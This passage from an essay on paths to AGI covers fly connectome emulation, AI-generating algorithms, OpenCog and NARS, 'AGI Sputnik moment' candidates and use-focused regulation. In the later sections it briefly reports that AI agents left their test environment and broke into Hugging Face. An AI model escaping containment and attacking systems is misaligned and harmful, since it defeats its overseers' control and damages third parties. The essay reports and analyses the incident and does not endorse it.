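| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain scanned, with checking under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Mouse | 1 cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons, or 1% |
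| Human | 1 cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain | Very small areas, in hospital patients |

The map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord appeared in the journal *Cell* in September 2026. It includes more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections, according to IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*.

*Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант, explains that a map of this kind leaves out how strong each signal is and how connections change with learning. Modellers have to fill these gaps with assumptions. In a 2024 model of the female fly's brain, each neuron adds up the signals it receives, slowly leaks charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. Every neuron has the same threshold and timing, because nobody can measure them cell by cell. When the modellers switch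 on the sugar-sensing neurons, activity spreads to the neuron that extends the proboscis, as it does in a real fly. The model also predicted which neurons in between would matter, and tests on living flies confirmed some of these predictions but not others.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual body and released a video of the fly walking, cleaning itself and eating. Its chief executive appeared to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly, and the claim drew millions of views. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company's technical account, describes a much more limited system. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes signals from the virtual world to the brain model and a few of the model's outputs to the body. Eon uses only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from a real fly's brain. Separately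 trained controllers move the legs, the team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects movement, and what the virtual fly sees hardly influences what it does.

Two weeks later Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, published a "digital sphinx", in which a simulated worm nervous system makes a fly's body walk. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes other neuroscientists who think that even a random network might make the body walk with this kind of training. A realistic walk is therefore very weak evidence that the simulated brain is accurate. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and one of Zanichelli's co-authors, largely accepted the point and said he would rather call the fly a digital twin or an embodied model. Even Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, responded to the video by calling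 for agreed standards of success.

Stanford researchers plan to build a digital twin of the human brain and train it on five years of new data. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. Unless the twin also reproduces the brain's internal causes, it would be a simulation in Zanichelli's sense, and this route to AGI would look much like ordinary machine learning.

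Brain emulation uses narrow AI mainly for tracing neurons. International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* describes one AI model that fills in the small gaps between blocks of a fruit fly's tissue and another that follows each neuron through the images. But people have traced neurons without AI. In the early 1970s, biologists in Cambridge bought a computer to trace a worm's neurons, realised after about two years that it was far too weak, and traced them by hand instead, using coloured markers on photographic prints.

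Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the worm's map cost about $16,500 per neuron and that recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. A human brain has some 86 billion neurons, so mapping it at the worm's price would cost about $1.4 quadrillion, more than ten times the world's yearly economic output. At the zebrafish price it would cost $8.6 trillion, though human neurons are larger and harder to trace. Faster microscopes account for some of the saving, but mapping a human brain would be hopeless without tracing software.

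Even if mapping became cheaper, researchers would still have to work out what the neurons do. No method has yet recorded 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording whole mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They hope to learn in small animals how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, and then apply this to larger brains. Nobody yet knows which biological details an emulation needs.

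### Searching for the learning algorithm

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, describes most AI research as a "manual" approach, in which people discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one and hope that somebody will eventually combine them. He lists dozens of blocks, such as memory, attention and planning, and points out that a block may work well with some others and badly with the rest. He proposes an "AI-generating algorithm" that would automate this work by searching for the design of a neural network, learning the rule by which the network learns, and inventing the problems on which to train it.

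Clune's argument from the history of AI resembles Sutton's. In computer vision, people first wrote the whole program by hand, then wrote only the features and let the machine learn how to use them, and from about 2012 let it learn everything. Clune expects the same to happen to the design of learning systems. He also argues that this is the only approach we know can work, because Darwinian evolution, a simple process, produced the human mind.

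Evolution shows that general intelligence can arise without AI of any kind. It is a less useful guide for engineers because, as Clune accepts, it needed an unfathomable amount of computation. Human minds also evolved from animal minds with narrower abilities, so evolution may have had to produce narrower intelligence first. Clune says his approach could answer how often general intelligence emerges after narrow intelligence.

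Researchers have made progress on parts of the plan. By 2019, automated searches had found network designs that classified images better than the best human designs. In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers reported in *Nature* that a computer had discovered a reinforcement-learning rule, DiscoRL, that outperformed human-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games. The same year, Clune and others presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program and keeps a collection of earlier versions to build on. Its success rate on a set of real software repairs rose from 20% to 50%.

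All of these borrowed heavily from existing AI. The searches for network designs used image classification as their test, DiscoRL came from training agents on games, and the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the code around a language model that others had already trained. Clune allowed for some borrowing, since researchers might have to supply the basic materials of the networks. He thought inventing good training problems was the hardest and least studied part. A system that starts with almost nothing and becomes generally intelligent is still far off.

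### Designs that aim at generality

Ben Goertzel and his colleagues launched OpenCog as an open-source project in 2008. Its centre is a large network of concepts and relations called the Atomspace. Several processes read from the network and write to it, including one for reasoning with probabilities, one for evolving small programs, and one for allocating attention among items. Goertzel hoped that sharing the network would produce the "cognitive synergy" that he thinks separate components lack. OpenCog's successor, Hyperon, has its own programming language, MeTTa. MeTTa programs are part of the same network as the knowledge, so the system can examine and rewrite them.

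Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, began from a definition. He takes intelligence to be the ability to adapt while working with too little knowledge and too few resources. His Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, or NARS, therefore treats no belief about the world as certain, and it gives the best answer it can find in the time available. Each belief has a frequency $f$ and a confidence $c$:

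$$f = \frac{w^{+}}{w}, \qquad c = \frac{w}{w + k}$$

Here $w$ is the amount of evidence about the belief, $w^{+}$ is the part that supports it, and $k$ is a constant, usually 1. If NARS has observed one raven and it was black, the belief that ravens are black has a frequency of 1 but a confidence of only 0.5. After ten ravens, nine of them black, the frequency is 0.9 and the confidence is about 0.91. Confidence never reaches 1, so new evidence can always change a belief.

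Conclusions are less certain than the beliefs behind them. When NARS chains two beliefs, it multiplies their frequencies to get the conclusion's frequency, then multiplies that by both confidences to get the conclusion's confidence. Suppose it believes that ravens are birds ($f = 1$, $c = 0.9$) and that birds fly ($f = 0.9$, $c = 0.9$). It concludes that ravens fly, with a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of about 0.73. The design is general because the same rules apply to any subject.

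But despite their general rules, neither OpenCog nor NARS has yet produced anything close to the breadth of GPT-5. Developers have used parts of OpenCog to analyse genetic data and control virtual characters, and versions of NARS have learned simple games and monitored street traffic. In the traffic project, an ordinary neural network detected the cars and pedestrians, and NARS reasoned about what they were doing. Hyperon's developers also want to connect it to language models.

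Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, favour designs of this kind, known as cognitive architectures, but admit that none has shown enough commercial promise to attract wide use or much funding. They attribute this partly to inefficient designs with too many separate modules and partly to the lack of a deep theory of learning. They also suggest that carefully checked answers from language models could supply the general knowledge such a system needs. Even a purpose-built AGI would then depend on language models, which it was meant to replace.

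### What is possible and what is likely

Narrow AI is almost certainly not strictly necessary for AGI. It is logically possible for people to trace a brain by hand, and evolution produced general intelligence before computers existed.

It is much easier to defend the claim that, in practice, people are very unlikely to build AGI without help from narrow AI. Brain emulation uses tracing software as a research tool that need not be part of the finished mind, while NARS used a narrow vision system as a working component. Emulation would be impossibly expensive without tracing software, whereas Wang could still study reasoning without a camera. Both routes would probably take longer without narrow AI, which is enough to support the claim that narrow progress helps.

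### Whether narrow success diverts effort

Peter Voss, who contributed to the book that launched the term AGI and now works at the AI company Aigo.ai, believes that success in narrow AI holds AGI back. He and Jovanović call this the "narrow AI trap". A team sets out to build a system that can learn for itself, but investors want a demonstration and reviewers want a better benchmark score. Often the quickest way to provide either is for the programmers to solve the problem themselves and build in their solution. For example, if a general learner had to handle customer refunds by the spring, the programmers could meet the deadline by writing the refund rules by hand, but the system would be no better at learning the next company's rules.

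They think benchmarks make this worse, because an early general system will do badly on tests designed for narrow ones. Goertzel has similarly argued that a general system may perform poorly until all its parts are in place. In the earlier toy case, a funder who looked only at the specialist's own task would back the specialist over the generalist.

Goertzel's wider view is that building broad intelligence is a different kind of problem from building narrow intelligence. He called this the core AGI hypothesis in a 2014 survey of the field. If he is right, a long series of narrow successes needn't bring AGI closer, much as Dreyfus argued in describing the first-step fallacy. Clune thought that combining all the building blocks might take a large team years of work, in something like the Apollo programme. He saw academia as an obstacle to this because it rewards small teams for publishing a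 few papers a year.

These pressures are real, but Voss and Jovanović don't measure how much effort they divert. Voss also has a stake in the answer, because his company is developing a rival approach. The two count work as serious AGI research only if it forms a clear step in a detailed overall plan, and they say research on generative AI does not. But language models became far more general without such a plan, so this test excludes the most successful approach so far.

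### Critics of language models

Yann LeCun and Rich Sutton also think the field is putting too much into the wrong approach, but they are criticizing general-purpose models, which they consider too limited. Their criticism therefore gives little support to the idea that chess engines or medical scanners are holding AGI back.

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told AFP that scaling up language models would not by itself lead to human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). He thinks machines need to learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video and other sensory data, and to plan by predicting the effects of their actions. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, which develops models of this kind, known as "world models".

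Sutton argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a language model learns what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent has goals, acts, and learns from what happens next. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake those that depend on human text, which would be another case of his bitter lesson. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code partly meets this objection, but it normally takes place during training. The model's weights usually stay fixed once people are using it, so it doesn't keep learning from experience as Sutton wants.

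Many researchers shared these doubts in early 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field. About 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported the survey question as being about scaling up large language models, but it covered all current approaches. A respondent could also expect language models to be a major part of AGI and still doubt that scaling alone would be enough.

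AAAI (2025) received 475 responses. About 67% of respondents worked mainly in academia, 19% were in corporate research, 53% were in North America, and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% answered on reasoning and 31% on AI with a physical body, so the 76% figure probably comes from fewer than 475 people. Those who chose a topic may also differ from those who skipped it.

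The other answers give some support to alternative routes. Of those who answered on reasoning, 62% thought that symbolic methods, which include NARS, would have to supply at least half of the techniques for human-level reasoning. Only 35% of those who answered on AI with a physical body thought evolution was a promising way to build such systems.

### The reply from progress and money

The survey predates GPT-5 and large gains in mathematics and coding. Voss and Jovanović wrote in 2023 that language models fundamentally lacked robust reasoning, a judgement that looks much weaker now. Their claim that AGI would need lifelong learning in real time has held up better, since GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. Recent progress doesn't prove that scaling will be enough, and developers have done more than scale, for instance by adding reinforcement learning.

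Commercial success has also brought in resources that a small field devoted to AGI could not have raised. Investors put $56 billion of venture capital into generative AI in 2024, according to Live Science. Even if most of the effort goes to narrow or commercial work, the total may grow enough to leave more for AGI. For example, 1% of 50,000 researchers is 500 people, while 10% of 1,000 is only 100. The large AI companies now have something like the big, concentrated teams that Clune thought academic culture would prevent.

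Other routes benefit as well. Google supplied much of the AI that traced the male fly's neurons, and Eon's virtual fly depends on earlier progress in mapping and machine learning. Brain modellers increasingly run their simulations on graphics processors, which manufacturers first developed for video games.

Still, most of the money goes to one family of designs. TechSpot reported that Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who contributed to the AAAI report, criticised the vast investment in scaling because no comparable effort had gone into understanding how the models work. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. A government that wanted to test the alternatives could make a large difference to such a small field without taking resources from narrow AI.

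## The "AGI Sputnik" moment, and whether it has come

Much of the money now going into language models arrived after the public had seen what those models could do. Ben Goertzel had long hoped that a striking demonstration would similarly attract money to AGI research. He called such a demonstration an "AGI Sputnik", after the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Sputnik did little more than circle the Earth and send radio beeps, but within a year the United States had set up NASA and begun to spend heavily on science education.

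### Origin and definition

*AGI Sputnik Moment*, an entry by Alex_Altair, pedrochaves and habryka in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, traces the term to a 2011 interview between Goertzel and Hugo de Garis, another AI researcher. According to the entry, the term refers only to an event that persuades people outside the field that AGI is practical, and doesn't imply a government programme like the space race. Goertzel hoped that such an event would bring in money for OpenCog.

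Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, defined the moment more carefully as a technological achievement that makes it "broadly evident to the public and policy makers" that useful human-level AGI is possible in the short to medium term. This definition requires a change in what people believe, but AGI need not exist and the belief can be wrong. Goertzel and Pitt considered that the moment might be "largely illusory", with severe technical obstacles slowing the work afterward.

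Goertzel and Pitt expected a convincing demonstration to make people outside the field start believing in AGI. Investors and governments would then pay for more research, talented people would join, and progress would speed up. Countries that held back would fall behind, which is one reason Goertzel and Pitt thought a ban would fail. But people can be impressed by a demonstration without concluding that AGI is near, and investors who do conclude this may still put their money into narrow products.

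### The robot toddler

The demonstration Goertzel had in mind was a system with roughly the general intelligence of a child of three or four. He and Yu proposed it in *OpenCog AGI Toddler Project*, a rough draft of a 2011 funding proposal that the US Justice Department later released among its files. The plan was for fifteen full-time staff in Hong Kong to finish the system by 2015 for $3 million in total.

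The same software would control characters in a video-game world and small humanoid robots that cost $15,000 each. Goertzel and Yu wanted both because virtual worlds lack the richness of the physical world and robots of the time had poor sensors and hands. OpenCog's code then covered about 40% of the planned design, and the team would write the rest.

The toddler had to learn new behaviour by trying things out and talking to people, without prepared training examples. It didn't have to be useful or do any particular trick. Goertzel and Yu thought that a viewer with no technical knowledge would sense that such a machine was on the path to human-level intelligence. They contrasted it with Deep Blue and Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but would have needed significant reprogramming to work in medicine or a call centre. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2011), a group that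 included Goertzel, made the same point about Watson.

The plan also reversed the order in the stepping-stone claim. Its makers would build the general child first, then educate it into specialists such as automated scientists and financial traders. Goertzel and Yu guessed that a system with ordinary common sense and several superhuman skills might follow around 2023.

Nobody gave such a demonstration by 2015. The machine that eventually led many people to take AGI seriously had no body and had learned mostly from human writing.

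### What AGI researchers expected from more money

In *What Would It Take to Move Rapidly Toward Beneficial Human-Level AGI?*, Goertzel (2010) described the smallest team that he thought could make reasonably fast progress on his project without a vast budget. He thought massively more funding would probably speed up the work, but others in his field doubted that it would help much.

The evidence comes from a survey at a conference on AGI in Washington in March 2009. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, questioned 21 participants, all but four of whom were actively doing AI research. They asked when AI would reach four milestones:

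- passing the Turing test, by conversing well enough to pass as a person;
- solving problems as well as a child in the third grade of school, at about age eight;
- doing scientific work worthy of a Nobel Prize;
- going beyond human level altogether.

They also asked how the dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Assuming the extra funding changed the predictions by only a few years, although a typing error meant that some participants considered $1 billion instead of $100 billion.

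Several respondents thought that massive funding would slow the field down, because scholars would turn to administration and making money. One feared that it would suppress dissenting views. Many believed that AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few capable people, and some recalled Japan's Fifth Generation project, a well-funded programme of the 1980s that followed a single approach and failed. Goertzel and colleagues thought these doubts were very likely sincere, since the doubters would have been the first candidates for the money. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the journal version of the survey, reports particular scepticism about funding concentrated in a few approaches.

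Twenty-one people are a very small sample, and people who attend a conference on AGI probably expect it sooner than most. Still, they seem to have underestimated the effect of money. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026), more than seven times the survey's hypothetical budget. Not all of that is for AI, let alone AGI research. But by Genewein and colleagues' figures, without rising investment in hardware, effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of 11-fold. The respondents expected ideas to be the bottleneck, and they could not have known how well one family of designs would turn computing power into ability. Stuart Russell's complaint about the investment in scaling suggests that their worry about backing a single approach was better founded.

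They also disagreed, with good reason, about the order of the milestones. One respondent said that advances in language processing might let an AI pass a third-grade exam without making it as intelligent as a child. Something close to this happened with GPT-5, which excelled at school mathematics but, unlike an eight-year-old, could not store new memories.

There was little stir when a machine passed a five-minute Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had instructions to adopt a particular persona, the judges took it for the human 73% of the time. The organisers of the 2009 survey had told participants who asked about the test to imagine a one-hour version, because chatbots might find ways to cheat in five minutes. The result therefore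 doesn't show that the survey's milestone has been reached, but people once expected this sort of achievement to change everybody's mind.

### Testing Deep Blue and AlphaGo

Goertzel and Pitt's definition leads to three questions about any candidate for an AGI Sputnik moment. Was the achievement general, or at least a plausible sign of general ability? Did the public and policy makers come to see AGI as near? Did funding and policy change as a result? The definition covers only belief, but Goertzel expected changes in funding and policy to follow, and those are easier to measure.

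Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov was famous, and *Newsweek* had put the match on its cover with the headline "The Brain's Last Stand". Alex_Altair and colleagues call it a "narrow AI Sputnik moment", which is about right, since the machine could only play chess. Opinion about AGI hardly moved, even among specialists. Goertzel and colleagues report that in a poll at a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI, nine years after the match, 41% of researchers said computers would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would.

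AlphaGo had much larger consequences, at least in China. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee writes that more than 280 million people in China watched its match against Lee Sedol in March 2016, and calls the program's victories China's Sputnik moment. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in Wuzhen, China. Two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan. Kai-Fu Lee reports that China accounted for 48% of the world's venture funding for AI in 2017, more than the United States.

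AlphaGo probably strengthened the case of people who already wanted a national AI plan, but the timing, though suggestive, doesn't prove that the games caused it. Chinese ministries had already issued a three-year AI programme in May 2016, and the US government had published its own AI strategy that October. A plan for a national industry usually takes longer than two months to write. Chinese officials also stopped live broadcasts of the Ke Jie match, so the public had less chance to be impressed the second time.

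AlphaGo was also as narrow as Deep Blue, and much of the Chinese money went to narrow systems, including those of the face-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii. AlphaGo therefore does not meet the generality criterion, and there is little sign that it made most Chinese officials think AGI was near. They were alarmed that a foreign company was ahead in an important technology.

People often use "Sputnik moment" for the shock of discovering a rival's lead, but Goertzel meant a discovery about what is possible. The two are easy to confuse because the original Sputnik was both. AlphaGo was a Sputnik moment mainly in the first sense. It also shows that a narrow achievement can attract large sums of money and trained people without convincing anyone that AGI is close. Some of those people and resources can later move to general systems.

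### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Reuters reported that analysts at the bank UBS estimated it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. ChatGPT could attempt almost any written request, so users could test its breadth for themselves, which nobody had been able to do with AlphaGo.

ChatGPT was only a small technical advance. OpenAI had finished training the underlying series of models months earlier and had already offered similar ones to programmers. ChatGPT added training for conversation and a free website. Goertzel and Pitt wrote of a technological achievement, but ChatGPT changed people's minds largely by giving them access to technology that specialists already had.

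It is harder to say what they came to believe. Pew Research Center surveys found that the share of US adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in late 2022 to 52% in August 2023. This is only indirect evidence, because a person can worry about AI in hiring or schoolwork without expecting AGI.

AI researchers did bring their forecasts forward. In a 2022 survey, they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every possible task by 2060, and in a 2023 survey that date moved to 2047. Yet the same researchers put the date for a 50% chance of all occupations becoming fully automatable at 2116. The two questions are about nearly the same ability, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view of when AGI would come.

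Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* put private investment in generative AI at $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. Total private investment in AI fell that year, so part of the increase came from investors moving money within the field. Some growth would have happened anyway, since Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Still, it seems very unlikely that investors would have multiplied their spending on generative AI without ChatGPT or something like it.

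Goertzel had written about demonstrations as a way to win support for AGI, but ChatGPT also frightened people, and governments responded to their fears as well as their ambitions. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England about the risks of the most advanced models. Competition between states had already begun by the time ChatGPT appeared, as the United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China more than seven weeks earlier, on 7 October 2022.

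ChatGPT fits the definition better than any earlier event. It was broad, it reached the public and policy makers directly, and large changes in funding followed. But it would have failed the test Goertzel and Yu set for their toddler, because it had learned from an enormous collection of human text and did not keep acquiring skills by acting in the world.

### DeepSeek-R1

The event that most people called a Sputnik moment came two years later, when DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. On 26 January the American investor Marc Andreessen wrote on X that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment". The next day Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models, lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company in US history. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

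R1 was a general-purpose model, but OpenAI's o1 had shown similar reasoning four months earlier. R1 was surprising because a Chinese company had nearly matched the leading American models, apparently at much lower cost, and then let anyone download the model. Investors sold Nvidia shares because they feared that developers would need fewer chips, not because AGI suddenly looked possible.

The effect on funding is also doubtful. On 21 January, one day after R1 came out, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres. They could hardly have prepared it in a day. The big technology companies later increased their spending, but they had been doing so before R1. R1 was a Sputnik moment in Andreessen's sense of a rival catching up, and it probably sharpened existing competition. There is little reason to think that it gave policy makers new evidence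 about whether AGI was near.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the autumn of 2026

In 2026 AI companies came closer to claiming that they had reached AGI. In March, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "We've achieved AGI", but Fortune's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026) pointed out that nobody could agree on what that meant. Huang's statement is weak evidence because Nvidia profits from enthusiasm about AI.

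A stronger claim came with ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation designed to test generality. It consists of small interactive games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then act on them. The games are new to the player, so skill at familiar games is of limited help. People can solve all of them.

When ARC Prize released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize reported two scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

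The two results came from different harnesses, the software that passes each game to the model, carries out its moves and controls how much of the earlier play it can see. ARC Prize tests every company's model with the same standard harness and uses those scores for fair comparisons. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 37 points higher with the other, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context, the text it can draw on at any one time.

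OpenAI said Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". ARC Prize said it was not claiming Astra was AGI, and not only because of the harness. Even a perfect score would show only that a system could master unfamiliar games of one general kind. AGI would need to do as well at tasks that lack clear rules, quick feedback or a fixed end. The critic Gary Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI, according to Expansión (2026).

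Still, the rise from half a percent to 62.7% in about six months is hard to dismiss. Narrow systems lack the ability to cope with the unfamiliar, and Dreyfus and Mitchell both saw that lack as a serious obstacle. Better memory software may also count in a system's favour. A harness that worked across very different tasks without people rebuilding it would be part of a more general system, but if engineers had to adapt it for each kind of task, some of the generality would come from them.

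No test is likely to settle the question for everyone. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that even people who agree on a definition can argue about which tasks count and which humans set the standard.

Policy makers took the subject seriously that autumn. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Two days later the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Astra had come out only weeks earlier, but nobody can say how much the benchmark contributed, because there were other causes around the same time. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and detailed reports on the attack had appeared in late August. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called publicly for slower progress on 12 September.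 The attack probably alarmed politicians more than a score in a set of puzzle games did.

The investment can't have been a response to Astra either, because the four large technology companies had made their spending plans after their first-quarter results, months before Astra's release. By 2026, investment was coming before the demonstrations that were supposed to prompt it.

Forecasts still differed widely. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts, whose median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The institute's demanding definition required AI to outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In July the forecast on the website Metaculus was October 2032 for the first general AI system, under a different definition. Both forecasts predate Astra, and newer ones may give earlier dates.

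### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event before AGI would make people agree that it was near.

His title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. Only 10% did when two other people in the room, who were working with the psychologists, ignored it. People look to others to learn whether there is an emergency, so if everyone tries to look calm, everyone concludes that nothing is wrong.

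Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to react. It may be weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He argued that AI progress would produce warning signs, but no equivalent of a fire alarm.

Yudkowsky also doubted that experts would see AGI coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for another 50 years, but the brothers flew in 1903. If inventors can be so wrong about their own work, observers further away will probably do no better. He therefore expected respected researchers to keep saying that AGI was decades off until it was very close, because they would judge by how hard the work felt with the tools they had.

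There is still no agreement that AGI is near. AI systems have passed the Turing test, won Olympiad gold medals and improved rapidly on ARC-AGI-3, yet a panel of experts still puts AGI in the middle of the century. Forecasters have also underestimated progress on benchmarks. This fits Yudkowsky's argument well, though persistent disagreement would also be reasonable if AGI were decades away.

Yudkowsky's account of how people behave has done less well. Since 2023, heads of AI companies, Nobel laureates and heads of government have spoken openly about catastrophic risks from AI, so doing so no longer looks foolish. In 2026 OpenAI paused some training, and two rival governments agreed to talk. People evidently can react to signs of danger without a fire alarm. Yudkowsky could reply that these responses fall far short of what the danger calls for, and that he predicted that people would not agree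 *in time*. Nobody can test that prediction until AGI arrives, which would be too late to act on the result.

### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no threshold of AI ability will produce sudden effects on the world. They therefore reject the assumption behind both the Sputnik moment and the alarm.

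They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The first nuclear test was an unmistakable event, and the bomb's power did not depend on how businesses adopted it. A general-purpose technology affects the economy only as firms redesign their work around it, which takes years or decades. A system could meet a definition of AGI based on test performance without changing much outside the laboratory. If AGI is instead defined by its economic effects, we will be able to recognise it only long afterwards. Under either definition, knowing that AGI had arrived would not help a company or government decide what to do that day.

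The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy had raised a related problem in 2016. By the time a machine reaches human level in the last of many occupations, it will probably be far beyond that level in most of the others, so AI might seem to people watching at the time to "woosh" past the human-level milestones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to have had much the same impression. According to *Artificial general intelligence* (2026), a post on a personal blog, he said by December 2025 that "AGI kinda went whooshing by".

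The events of 2025 and 2026 support much of this. Huang's announcement of AGI had no notable effect. Astra gained 37 points from a change of harness, which makes any exact crossing point look arbitrary. Economic effects have also lagged behind test scores. McKinsey (2026) found that the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37% over a year in which many more large companies expanded their use of AI agents.

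But the July attack on Hugging Face is a problem for Kapoor and Narayanan's wider claim. The agents were able to cause harm without years of adoption, once they had enough hacking skill and a way out of the test environment. Some effects can therefore follow soon after a particular ability appears, even if no single threshold marks AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan could answer that this was a security failure, which ordinary precautions can address. That is a fair reply about one incident, but it depends on the precautions keeping up with systems that improve every few months.

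Yudkowsky and the two Princeton researchers agree that no event will settle the matter, but they disagree about what to do. Yudkowsky thinks people must act before they agree, because AI's capabilities are dangerous in themselves. Since the Princeton researchers think most of the danger and benefit comes from AI's use, they want people to stop preparing for one great arrival and concentrate on how society adopts it.

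### Goertzel's own position

Goertzel had already told an interviewer in 2020 that AGI research had reached a turning point and would now advance rapidly, according to Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020). When the World Economic Forum (2018) published researchers' guesses about when human-level AI would arrive, he jokingly named 8 December 2026, his sixtieth birthday, and said he would delay it until then "just to have a great birthday party".

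His later forecasts still put it in the future. TechRadar's *‘Well the end of aging and death wouldn’t be bad’* quotes him as expecting human-level AI in "three to five years". In *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, an interview with the technology journalist John Koetsier, he said language models are not essential to AGI and making them bigger would not be enough to produce it, but they could greatly speed up its creation. He has also suggested that language models could take over some 95% of human jobs without the creativity that human-level AGI needs.

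Even if these views are right, the moment could already have happened, because he defines it by what people believe. By that standard ChatGPT is the strongest candidate, although it made AGI seem possible to many people without making it "broadly evident" to most. The belief then spread over the next four years as models improved, spending grew and incidents reached the news. That is slow for a Sputnik moment, and no single achievement in that period did what Goertzel had hoped his toddler would do.

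If he is right about language models, the world has also become excited about a technology that will not reach AGI by itself. That would resemble the illusory "AGI Sputnik" moment that he and Pitt described in 2012, the only case where they thought governments might have time to negotiate treaties before AGI arrived.

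## Overseeing AI without aiming at its pace

If no event will settle whether AGI is near, a government may want rules that make sense either way. It could regulate harmful uses of AI and require evidence that systems are safe, without trying to speed up or slow down AI progress. A hospital could then use a diagnostic program only after someone had tested it on real patients, but developers could produce better programs as fast as they liked. With this neutral position, the government wouldn't have to decide whether narrow AI leads to AGI.

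### The case for regulating use

Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor, who deny that AGI is a milestone, defend this position most fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They distinguish AI methods, such as language models, from the products companies build with them and from people's use of those products. They think most benefits and risks come from use, so they want regulators to focus on it, with exceptions such as transparency requirements for developers.

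One of their examples is a program from the hospital software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made. Slower progress in AI research would not have helped the patients this narrow system missed, but a rule requiring independent trials in hospitals might have.

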